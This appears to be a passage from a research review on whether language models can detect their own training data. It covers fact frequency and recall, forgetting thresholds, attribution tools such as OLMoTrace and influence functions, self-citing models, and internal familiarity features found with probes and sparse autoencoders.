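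The study has other limits. Exact-match counts are only lower bounds, and errors in them would weaken any correlation. All the ordinary sentences come from six English novels. The loss test on Hubble's largest model perfectly identified passages inserted 256 times, so the study's results don't show that a few hundred copies have little effect. The Hubble passages were longer than one sentence, however, and the researchers knew exactly how many copies they had inserted. The study supports a narrower conclusion, that the loss on a short sentence reveals almost nothing about how many times it occurred unless the number is so high that the sentence is probably famous.

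### Recall of facts

Because a fact can be worded in many ways, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, rather than exact copies. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to over 55% on questions with about 10,000.

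People who could consult the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, while the models did worst on them. This suggests that the models' poor performance on rare facts wasn't just due to harder questions. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those that had few, because the first model had already done badly on them.

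The counts are rough, since only 33% of the 300 documents that Kandpal and colleagues checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question. They also found that the same facts tend to be common in different collections, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the five they compared. This makes it even harder with facts than with sentences to separate exposure in one collection from general fame.

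Later work used models with published training data and checkpoints (copies saved during training). Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, asked OLMo-7B about 1,197 facts in 12 languages. After 400,000 training updates, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's count and the chance of a correct answer was 0.93. This describes the overall trend, and the count is much less useful for predicting the answer to a single question. The best rule for English predicted a correct answer if at least 108 documents mentioned both subject and object. This rule was right 82% of the time, but the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have been right nearly as often.

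*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) improved the counts by labelling the people, places and things mentioned in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and trained twelve models on the labelled text. Accuracy tracked the number of passages that mentioned the subject and answer together more closely than it tracked the count for either one or its page views. However, between checkpoints, the largest model learned some facts that appeared in 10 passages or fewer and forgot some that appeared in more than 1,000. Among common facts, those it answered correctly had a somewhat larger share of passages that gave both names explicitly than those it got wrong.

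Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, fitted a curve to this relationship, using models that they had also trained on Wikipedia:

chance of a correct answer = 1 − [L₀ + x₀ / (1 + x)^α],

where x is the number of sentences that mention both subject and object. L₀ came out as 0 and x₀ as 0.88, and α was 0.12 for the best model, which had 360 million parameters. The formula then gives a 12% chance of a correct answer at zero occurrences, 34% at 10 and 49% at 100. It gives only 62% at 1,000, whereas the model's measured accuracy on facts with at least 1,024 occurrences was 85%, so the curve fits common facts poorly.

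Christoph and colleagues found that larger models did better mainly on rarer facts, while Gottesman and colleagues found an improvement mainly on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages. The difference may come from how they tested the models. Christoph and colleagues had each model rank a list of possible answers, so a slight preference for the correct one was enough, while Gottesman and colleagues required the model to produce the answer itself.

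Inserting invented facts into the training data avoids the problem of counting exposures. In *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and recall rose through 30%, 50% and 70% between about 10 and 100 exposures. Training with 4-bit numbers, which saves computation, required about 1.3 to 1.5 times as many exposures. The ordinary loss mostly did not show this, because common facts dominate the average. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), multiple-choice accuracy rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off around 1,000. The number of exposures needed depends on the model, the training method and the test.

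More repetition can also reduce what a model retains. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a billion-parameter model trained 100 times on the same documents. Its recall of facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, although its loss on the documents kept falling before levelling off.

### The learnability threshold

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation for why models fail to learn rare facts. The researchers resumed training OLMo models from saved checkpoints and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, verbatim or paraphrased, with 100 updates between appearances. After every update, the researchers measured the log-probability of a phrase that completed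 a statement about the subject.

Each appearance raised this log-probability, which then declined until the next one. To follow the decline, they defined

share retained at time t = [ℓ(t) − ℓ(before)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)],

where ℓ is the log-probability of the phrase, "before" is the moment before the passage first appeared, and "peak" is the high point after its last appearance. The share fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of later training:

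drop in share retained ≈ a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁).

With a = 0.25, a typical value for repeated passages, each tenfold increase in later training removes a quarter of the original gain. A fact with 80% of its gain left after 100 million tokens would have 55% left after a billion. Verbatim copies produced a larger immediate gain than paraphrases, but that gain faded faster, and both ended at a similar level.

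If the line continues, it eventually reaches zero. The learnability threshold, as Chang and colleagues call it, is the longest gap between encounters at which each one still adds to what is left from the last, so that the fact eventually becomes probable enough for the model to produce it. If the gaps are longer, each gain disappears before the next encounter, and the model never learns the fact, no matter how long training lasts. With a threshold of 100 billion tokens, for example, a fact would need about 40 evenly spaced encounters during a training run of 4 trillion tokens.

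The evidence that models lose facts completely is weak. For OLMo-7B, the fitted lines reached zero between about 70 billion and more than a trillion tokens, depending on the checkpoint and the type of statement. But the researchers followed the facts for only 1,500 updates after the last insertion, or about 6 billion tokens, so these figures extrapolate far beyond the data. They warn that the real threshold may differ from these estimates and vary between facts. They also measured probabilities and did not check whether the model would produce the facts. The experiment by Banaei and colleagues can't show whether the loss is eventually complete, because its documents still had a measurable effect when the stage ended after only 50 billion tokens.

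A different assumption about forgetting leads to a gradual threshold. *Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) analyses a simple model in which each pattern has its own strength and loses a fixed fraction d of it at every step. If the pattern appears with probability p at each step and η sets the size of an update, its average strength settles at

strength = full strength × (1 − d)ηp / [d + (1 − d)ηp].

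When the learning term, (1 − d)ηp, equals the forgetting term, d, the pattern keeps half its full strength. A pattern ten times rarer keeps about 9%, and one a hundred times rarer keeps about 1%. The strength never reaches zero as long as the pattern keeps appearing. In a real language model, patterns share weights, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows how a fact could be too rare for the model to recall and still leave a trace.

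Facts may also compete with each other. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, start from the observation that a model represents more facts than it has separate dimensions, so their representations overlap. On this account, the model recalls a fact only if its signal, which grows with its frequency, is stronger than the interference from the others, which shrinks as models grow. They asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked how accurate the references were. For the 16 models in their main analysis, they fitted

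accuracy = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The formula explained 60% of the variation. S is only a stand-in for frequency in the training data, and Smith and colleagues say that the results fit their account without ruling out others.

Interference from newer facts would explain why a model can fail to answer questions about a fact it hasn't fully lost. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model one fact after another. Facts learned from repeated statements kept about 69% of their original gain in log-probability even when the model could no longer answer any questions about them. In roughly 70% of its wrong answers, the model gave the most recently taught fact instead.

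### Present but not recalled, recalled but not present

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar gap in commercial models. They tested the models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the answer and had it complete the statement or answer a question. To see whether it could recall the fact without this help, they asked four questions. Two of these reversed the direction, for example by naming a club and asking which band played its first show there, instead of asking where Oasis first played.

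By these measures, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without intermediate reasoning. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Among the leading models, rare and popular facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage but often by more than 25 points in recall. The definitions account for part of the gap between storage and recall, since a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of the two completion tasks, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly. Even so, a wrong answer to one question is poor evidence that the fact was absent from the training data.

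Models can also answer correctly about facts that their training data may never have stated. The curve that Christoph and colleagues fitted gives a 12% chance of a correct answer for facts with no counted occurrences. Their simple count may have missed some statements of these facts, but Christoph and colleagues also suggest that models make educated guesses from related facts. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, inserting a passage into the training data also raised the probability of statements that were not in the passage but followed from combining several of its sentences.

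Liu and colleagues found that the model correctly answered many questions about facts that were rare in the question's language. For Arabic, the best threshold for predicting a correct answer was 3,485 documents. The model correctly answered 209 questions about facts below that threshold, and these accounted for nearly all of the wrong predictions. They attribute most such successes to transfer from English, where the same facts were common. In those cases the fact was in the training data, but not necessarily in Arabic. Many of the successes were about continents or religions, which have few possible answers, so some may have been lucky guesses.

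### Estimating frequency from a model's internal activity

Frequency may leave a clearer mark inside a model than in its answers. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined relations such as the one between a singer and a band. As a model processes a text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. For some relations, a simple formula approximates how the model gets from the subject to the object:

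o ≈ Ws + b,

where s is the list for the subject ("John Lennon") in a middle layer, o is the list from which the model predicts the object ("The Beatles"), and W and b are a matrix and a vector that the researchers estimate from eight examples. To test the formula, they used it to alter the representation of one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer, for instance that Miles Davis played the guitar.

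The formula worked almost perfectly for relations whose subjects and objects appeared together often enough, which on average meant about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this held both early in training and at the end. But a model can recall facts without such a simple structure. OLMo-7B named the constellations of stars with 84% accuracy, although the alteration succeeded only 44% of the time and each star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average.

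Merullo and colleagues then predicted how often terms had appeared in the training data, using measures of how well the formula worked. For relations left out of the fitting, about 70% of the predictions for objects such as "The Beatles" were within a factor of ten of the true count. Predictions based only on the model's probabilities and accuracy were much worse. When they fitted the method on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, 65% of the predictions were within a factor of ten, compared with 31% for always guessing the average.

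These frequency estimates are too imprecise for checking individual facts. The closest measure of a fact's frequency is how often its subject and object appeared together, and predictions of that were barely better than guessing the average. The choice of subject could also change the estimate greatly. For "Princess Diana", which occurred 27,094 times in GPT-J's data, the estimate was 5,826 with Prince William as the subject and 131 with Prince Harry.

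Fame could also explain the method's success on GPT-J. Large collections agree so closely about which facts are common that a method detecting only general popularity could carry over from one model to another. Merullo and colleagues used only terms and pairs that occurred more than once, so their results don't show whether the method could recognize a term that was missing from the training data.

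## Can an answer be traced to the training documents behind it?

A membership test checks whether a model trained on a given document. Training-data attribution instead traces something the model wrote to the training documents behind it. Those documents may match the answer, meaning they contain the same words, or they may have caused it, meaning the model would have answered differently without them. If a thousand pages contain a phrase from the answer, any one of them may have made no difference, and pages that share no phrase with the answer may have helped produce it.

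### Documents that match

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the full training data of several open OLMo models for word-for-word matches with an answer. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2, that data is 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

The program first finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur in the data. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the researchers' speed test, contains about 105,000 possible stretches, so checking each one would take too long. Infini-gram's sorted list of positions lets the program do just one lookup per token instead. Each lookup searches for the passage from that token to the end of the answer. The data almost never contain the whole passage, but the lookup shows where it would stand in the sorted list, and one of its two neighbours there must share the longest possible opening with it.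 Among the sorted endings of "banana", for instance, "anab" would stand between "ana" and "anana", so its longest match is "ana".

Many of these matches are short runs of common words. To filter them out, the program computes

p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token n)

for each match, where p is a token's share of all the tokens in the training data. Long matches with unusual words have the lowest values, and the program keeps the lowest, about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and merges overlapping matches and repeated documents. Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards words shared with the prompt and the answer, especially rare ones. Finding the matches and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds per answer on average.

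The researchers used GPT-4o as a judge, and it rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant. The tool did worse in a test that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) described in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*. He asked the model for a conference biography of himself, and it wrongly described him as a co-founder of Cohere who now works at Anthropic. The tool matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a page about someone else, and none of the documents he saw related to him.

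Matches of this length often occur by chance. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), texts that were not in the training data had matches with it that averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens, and the longest was 49. The part of an answer that matters can also have few matches. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to 26,382 English answers to moral questions. Little of the text matched the training data, and the matches were mostly in the reasoning rather than the final judgement. Liu and colleagues themselves warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of an answer or as evidence for it.

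The same search can prove that a string is absent. If the longest match starting at some token is nine tokens long, then no document in the index contains the ten-token string that starts there. But users can't tell this from the tool's display, which hides most matches. For an answer of 458 tokens, the tool keeps only 23 matches, so an unmarked phrase may well be in the data. To confirm that a phrase is missing, users have to query the index directly, and even that can't rule out paraphrases.

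### Documents that caused the answer

The direct way to test whether a document caused an answer is to remove it from the training data, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. The answer can stay the same even when the removed document contained it word for word. In *Train Once, Answer All*, the retrained model could still complete many of the deleted sequences.

Influence functions avoid the retraining by using the finished model to estimate what removing a document would do. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

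influence of document z on answer q = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z),

where g is the gradient of the loss on a text, and H, called the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. The gradients show how training on each text would move the weights. If the document and the answer would move them in similar directions, training on the document probably made the answer more likely. H⁻¹ gives less importance to directions in which even a small move would sharply raise the loss on the training data as a whole.

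Suppose a model had only two weights, and the gradient was (1, 2) for the answer, (3, 1) for document A and (1, 2) for document B. Multiplying the answer's gradient by each document's, weight by weight, and adding the products gives 5 for both documents. If the training loss curves ten times as sharply along the second weight as along the first, H⁻¹ divides the second product by ten. Document A then scores 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 and document B scores 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, so removing A should lower the answer's probability more than removing B.

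For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion billion entries, far too many to compute or invert. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three approximations. GradSim leaves H out, as in the first calculation above. TrackStar estimates H from compressed gradients, and K-FAC breaks H into a smaller piece for each layer of the model. All three still need a gradient for every document, so researchers often score only a sample.

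The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier, and the standard mathematical fixes change what the score measures. The effect of removing one document varies between training runs because training is partly random. If a hundred documents state the same fact, removing any one may change almost nothing, even though the model would not know the fact if all of them were removed.

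### Do influential documents state the fact?

Several studies have checked whether the most influential documents state the fact in the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues summarize two from 2025. Ruis and others studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting the fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases. The developers of TrackStar found that BM25 was better than their own method at retrieving text that stated the fact. According to *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), they also found that the influential documents and those stating the fact matched more closely with larger models and more training data.

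Poor agreement could mean the scores are wrong, or that documents that don't state a fact do help a model answer questions about it. Sindlinger and colleagues investigated this by retraining small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that mentioned only one part, unless that name was very common. A model trained on all of Wikipedia knew 261 facts that the model trained on the filtered version did not. Apart from random differences between the two training runs, this gap must be due to the removed sentences.

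The influence scores found few of those sentences. Even with the best method, only 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences named both parts of the fact. The figure was 35% for a model trained on a different collection. In a closer look at K-FAC's top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model, 66% named only one part and 19% named both.

The method explains some of this. The researchers had scaled all gradients to the same length, which favoured very short sentences such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They also counted sentences with only one of the names as misses, although they had removed many of those as well. But part of the result may be real. Text about Paris that never mentions France could make Paris a more likely answer to a question about capitals.

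Influence scores can work well when the relevant documents share an obvious property. In a test of one grammatical construction, found in sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained it. *Small edits, large models* (2026) used MAGIC, a method that should come closer to the true effect of removing documents but is hard to scale, on a training set of only 236 documents, about half of them Wikipedia edits related to animal advocacy. In each of five runs, the ten documents that most influenced answers about animal welfare were all such edits.

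For large models, influence scores can help identify useful kinds of text. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that scored 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's training data. Literature was the category most closely tied to the model's performance on a test of social reasoning. When the researchers made the model unlearn the most influential literary documents, its test score fell further than when it unlearned random ones.

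These methods cannot show that a document or a fact was absent from the training data. The Olmo 3 study scored less than 0.5% of its documents. Any ranking has a top ten, even if no document states the fact. A low score may mean that a document was irrelevant, that many others contained the same information, or that the approximation failed. The formula can also score texts that were not in the training data, because it needs only their gradients.

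Searching an index and computing influence both require the training data. A deployed model does not have that data, and for most commercial models only the developer could use either method.

### Models that name their own sources

If a model learned during training which document each fact came from, it would not need the training data to trace an answer to its source. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to teach this to a model with 1.1 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 documents containing facts about invented people and gave each an identifier. For example, the identifier for a document about people named Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston was "bro-goo-aus-joh".

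The researchers first trained the model on the documents together with their identifiers, then on example questions, each with an answer and the identifier of its source. These questions covered only half of the documents, so the researchers could use the other half to test whether the model had linked facts to sources in the first stage.

The model did poorly on this test when the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document. Repeating it after every sentence worked much better. When the model answered a question correctly, its first choice of document was right 47% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model links an identifier that appears once to the whole document, whereas a question concerns a single fact. Repetition made the training text about 80% longer, and the method also required several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders.

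Huang and colleagues found that this approach worked much less well on real documents. They added titles as identifiers to Wikipedia articles, web pages, arXiv papers and invented documents that were new to the model. With titles at the ends of passages, only 2.4% of a 7-billion-parameter model's citations for questions about arXiv papers were correct. Repeating the titles after each fact barely helped.

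They then developed a method called active indexing, which uses other language models to generate about seven times as much additional text. Some of this text asks and answers questions about a named document, which teaches the model to recall what a given document says. The rest combines claims from several documents and gives the source's title after each claim, which teaches it to name the source of a fact. The share of correct citations rose to 33% for arXiv papers, 29% for web pages and 24% for the invented documents. It reached 31% for Wikipedia, but adding titles to the text had already brought it to 24% there, partly because Wikipedia titles are often easy to guess.

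Guessing from titles does not explain all of the improvement. In a separate test on the invented documents, about 40% of citations were correct even when many other titles resembled the statement more closely than the correct title did. The model was better at recognizing a document than at citing it. When given a full document, it ranked the correct title first 95% of the time, compared with 54% when given a question and its own answer.

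A self-citing model can also invent a source. To prevent this, both teams restricted the model to existing document identifiers, but it can still cite the wrong document. When asked how Boston was addressing the digital divide, Huang and colleagues' model cited a document about smart cities that had a plausible title but did not support the answer.

These models also had little chance in training to learn that a claim might have no source. Khalifa and colleagues prompted their model for an identifier after every answer. Huang and colleagues generated supporting documents for unsupported claims in their training answers. So a citation from either model is poor evidence that the fact was in the training data. Neither study tested whether a missing citation would show that the fact was absent.

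Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DebugLM*, taught two models with about 8 billion parameters to name the dataset behind an answer, rather than the document. They trained the models on five datasets and taught them to add the dataset's tag to an answer when the prompt began with a special token. The tags were correct about 96% of the time on average, but a separate classifier with a billion parameters was correct 98 to 99% of the time without using the larger models' weights. The tags were more reliable than methods that worked from outside the models when the answer was a single letter, because those methods then had almost no text to work with.

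The test questions had not been in the training data, so a correct tag shows only which dataset a question resembles, not that the question or its answer was in that dataset. Developers can't add the tags to a finished model without further training, and someone could deliberately train a model to give false tags. Both models had also acquired most of their knowledge from untagged data before this training began.

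## Do models carry an internal signal of what is familiar?

Psychologists distinguish recall (producing something from memory) from recognition (judging whether one has encountered it before). People often recognize a face without recalling the name. *Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory* (2007), a study of simulated neural networks, argues that recognition should be easier because judging whether an item is old or new requires only one bit of information, while recall requires the item's whole content. A language model that can't reproduce a text or name its source might therefore still carry an internal signal that it was trained on that text.

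In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) ran a classic recognition experiment on 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Orhan trained each model on 600 sentences from blog posts too recent to be in its original training data, then paired each sentence with a new one. The model counted as recognizing the old sentence if its loss was lower on that sentence than on the new one. After a single exposure, nearly all the models recognized the old sentence in almost every pair, more often than people did in a similar experiment from 1967. Accuracy stayed very high even when the new sentence differed from the old one by as little as "duty" in place of "obligation".

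Recall was harder than recognition. Most models needed three exposures to a sentence before they could complete it almost perfectly from its first half. When Orhan continued training one of the models on news text, its recall fell steeply within about ten updates, while its recognition declined much less.

Orhan made remembering easy by choosing training settings that maximized memory and giving the models only 600 sentences to remember. Banaei and colleagues found that one exposure has a far weaker effect in a much larger training run. Orhan's test also relied on the researcher to compare the losses of two sentences. Anyone with access to the model can do this, but it doesn't show that the model itself has a signal that marks one of them as old. To look for such a signal, researchers have to examine the model's internal activity.

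### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer adds its output to the list of numbers that represents a token. A familiarity signal would be a pattern in these numbers that differs depending on whether something was in the training data.

The simplest tool for finding one is a probe, a small classifier that takes the list as its input. A linear probe computes

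score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b),

where the h's are the numbers in the list, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the researcher fits the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples. With only two numbers, 1.5 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1 and b = 0, the sum is 2.5 and the score is 0.92. The researcher then checks the probe on examples it was not fitted to. A probe will use anything that separates the two groups, including their age or style, so it inherits every flaw in the choice of examples. Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is there, and the model may make no use of it.

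A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, small network that rewrites each list x as a much longer list a, consisting mostly of zeros, and then rebuilds the original from it:

a = f(x·W₁ + b₁)

rebuilt x = a·W₂ + b₂,

where f sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes

(squared error of the rebuilt x) + λ × (number of non-zero entries in a),

so the network learns to describe each list with as few entries as it can. The entries are called latents or features, and many correspond to something that people can name. Anthropic (2024), in *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, described millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's own models, including features for San Francisco and the chemist Rosalind Franklin.

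Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that sparse autoencoders do worse than simpler methods at detecting a concept the researcher has named in advance, but argue that the method's strength is finding concepts nobody thought to look for.

Each latent also has a direction d, its row of W₂, which researchers can use to test whether the model relies on it. They add a multiple of the direction to the model's activity,

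new x = x + α·d,

and see whether the output changes. This is called steering.

### Known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied these tools to Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers dropped the cases in between. At the last token of each name, they recorded which latents were active and computed

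separation score = (share of known entities on which a latent is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active).

A latent that is active on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. The researchers reversed the subtraction to find latents that mark unknown entities. To find a general signal, they ranked latents by their lowest score across the four kinds of entity and chose the top one.

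In the smaller model, one of the two winning latents is active on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the other is active on the non-existent player "Wilson Brown" and the altered titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". As a check, the researchers tested the latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity latents were active more often on these titles and the known-entity latents less often, although some of the titles may have appeared in the training data by coincidence.

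Steering showed that the model uses these directions. The researchers asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown entities. It normally refused some of them on the grounds that it lacked the information, but it refused almost all of them when the researchers added the unknown-entity direction. Adding the known-entity direction lowered the refusal rate slightly, and removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights lowered it a lot. Adding the unknown-entity direction could also make the model refuse a question about a well-known player, and adding the known-entity direction could make it invent facts about Wilson Brown.

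Ferrando and colleagues traced part of the mechanism to components that copy a person's attributes from the name to the place where the answer begins. Adding the unknown-entity direction makes these components attend less to the name. But the intervention was strong, about twice the size of the model's normal activity, and its effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers found these directions in the base model, which had not been trained as an assistant. Assistant training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal. The signal had much less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering shifted this answer only slightly.

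### A refusal that is on by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's activity into features and estimated how strongly each feature raised or lowered the activity of others.

When the model was just continuing a text, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". As an assistant, it apologized and said that it could find no definite record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. Part of their input came from features that are active in any conversation with a user, so the model refuses by default. A second group of features, for unfamiliar names, also appears to switch on by default whenever a name is mentioned.

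When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". This mechanism doesn't need to record that Batkin was missing from the training data, because the model treats him as unknown when nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, which are active by default.

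The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes expressed uncertainty. But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make it refuse to answer the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be far stronger than normal activity to have an interesting effect. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

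The circuit can fail because the model can recognize a name without knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several known-entity and known-answer features were active, more weakly than for Jordan but strongly enough that the model gave a plausible title instead of refusing. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, it refused. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by the less famous researcher Josh Batson.

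Errors of this kind are hard to detect from a model's internal states. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had two open models complete 12,293 factual statements. They sorted the wrong answers by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name and measuring how much its prediction changed. The name matters a lot when a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, because Obama and Chicago often appear together in its training data, but it hardly matters when the model gives Portland as the birthplace of an obscure Brenda Johnston.

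Existing detectors distinguished the second kind of error from correct answers with an AUC of about 0.86 to 0.93. On the first kind, the AUC was only 0.48 to 0.69 for LLaMA 3. Internally, a wrong answer about a familiar person looks much like a right one. Some of that similarity follows from how the researchers sorted the errors, but they found the same pattern when they disturbed other parts of the computation.

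### Ability to answer, fame and exposure

These entity signals could track several things. Ferrando and colleagues defined "known" by correct answers and did not check the training data, which Google has not published. A singer whose biography was in the data would still count as unknown if the model got every question wrong, and Calderon and colleagues found that leading models often can't recall facts they have stored. A few lucky guesses could also make an entity that was not in the data count as known. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error.

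*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) used the same kind of latents but defined the groups differently, contrasting famous names such as "Harry Potter" with artificial ones such as "Jaime Vasquez". This comparison leaves out obscure real people, for whom the question of membership in the training data is most interesting.

Fame accounts for much of what these methods pick up. Cheang and colleagues found that 94% of answers about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views were errors that hardly depended on the name, compared with 34% for the most viewed subjects. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found that how often an entity occurs in the OLMo models' training data correlates strongly with its popularity on Wikipedia. The link between popularity and internal signals varies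 between models. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) used a probe that could separate real from invented names in every model family tested, but its scores followed popularity appreciably only in the two families adapted to Polish.

Researchers could separate exposure from ability by defining a fact as "known" according to how often it appears in the training data. This is possible for the models that Gottesman and colleagues trained on labelled Wikipedia text. The result would sometimes differ from a definition based on correct recall, since those models recalled some rare facts and failed to recall some common ones.

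In *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, Suslov (2026) controlled exposure by training Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, on questions and answers about invented people until it answered all 384 sampled training questions correctly. A small network called the Knowledge Expert then used the model's activity at the end of each new question to predict whether the question was about people from the training set, people left out of it, or a mixture. A second network, the Decision Expert, also used the activity at the end of the model's answer to predict whether the answer was reliable.

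The Knowledge Expert was right 67 to 69% of the time, compared with a baseline of 40% for always choosing the most common category. It was right on only about half of the mixed questions. In the basic version, it was right on 81% of yes/no questions, which state a possible fact about someone, but on only 47% of open questions, where that baseline was 39%. The Decision Expert judged about 74% of answers correctly. Letting the experts read the model's weights as well did not improve the overall prediction of exposure.

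This is a modest result for a model that had learned its training facts almost perfectly. It also barely separates exposure from ability, because the model's answers counted as reliable for 798 of the 800 test questions about people from the training set. Suslov did not test how well a classifier could predict exposure from the question's wording alone, so the wording may explain some of the success.

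The same doubt applies to probes that predict whether a model's answer will be correct. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) found that, on full test sets, probes on the model's own activity often predicted this no better than probes on a different model's activity. Such probes may mostly detect that a question is hard for any model, although averages over a full test set could hide a model-specific signal on questions where models differ. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of the visible answer predicted its correctness at least as well as internal probes did.

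Familiarity may also affect how stable a model's judgments of truth are. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models whether true statements were correct, first on their own and then after a list of 100 other statements. When the list contained familiar fictions, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, the median model stopped accepting 27% of the true statements about cities it had accepted before. When the list contained made-up places such as "Norminsk", the median was 51% or 53%, depending on how the researchers had constructed the names. Probes of the models' internal activity showed corresponding changes of less than 2%.

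Dies and colleagues could not check the training data either, and assumed that well-known fiction was in it and newly made-up names were not. They matched the letter patterns of the made-up names to those of real or fictional ones, which makes odd spelling a less likely explanation for their results. A long list of nonsense could still push a model towards the permitted answer "neither true nor false".

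### From names to documents

Even a perfect signal for familiar entities would not show whether a model had trained on a particular document. An article about Michael Jordan published this morning would activate the known-entity features, although no existing model has trained on it. An article about an obscure player probably would not activate them, even if it had appeared once in the training data. The signal for a name can build up over thousands of texts, but a single document leaves only a faint trace that is easily confused with the effect of related documents.

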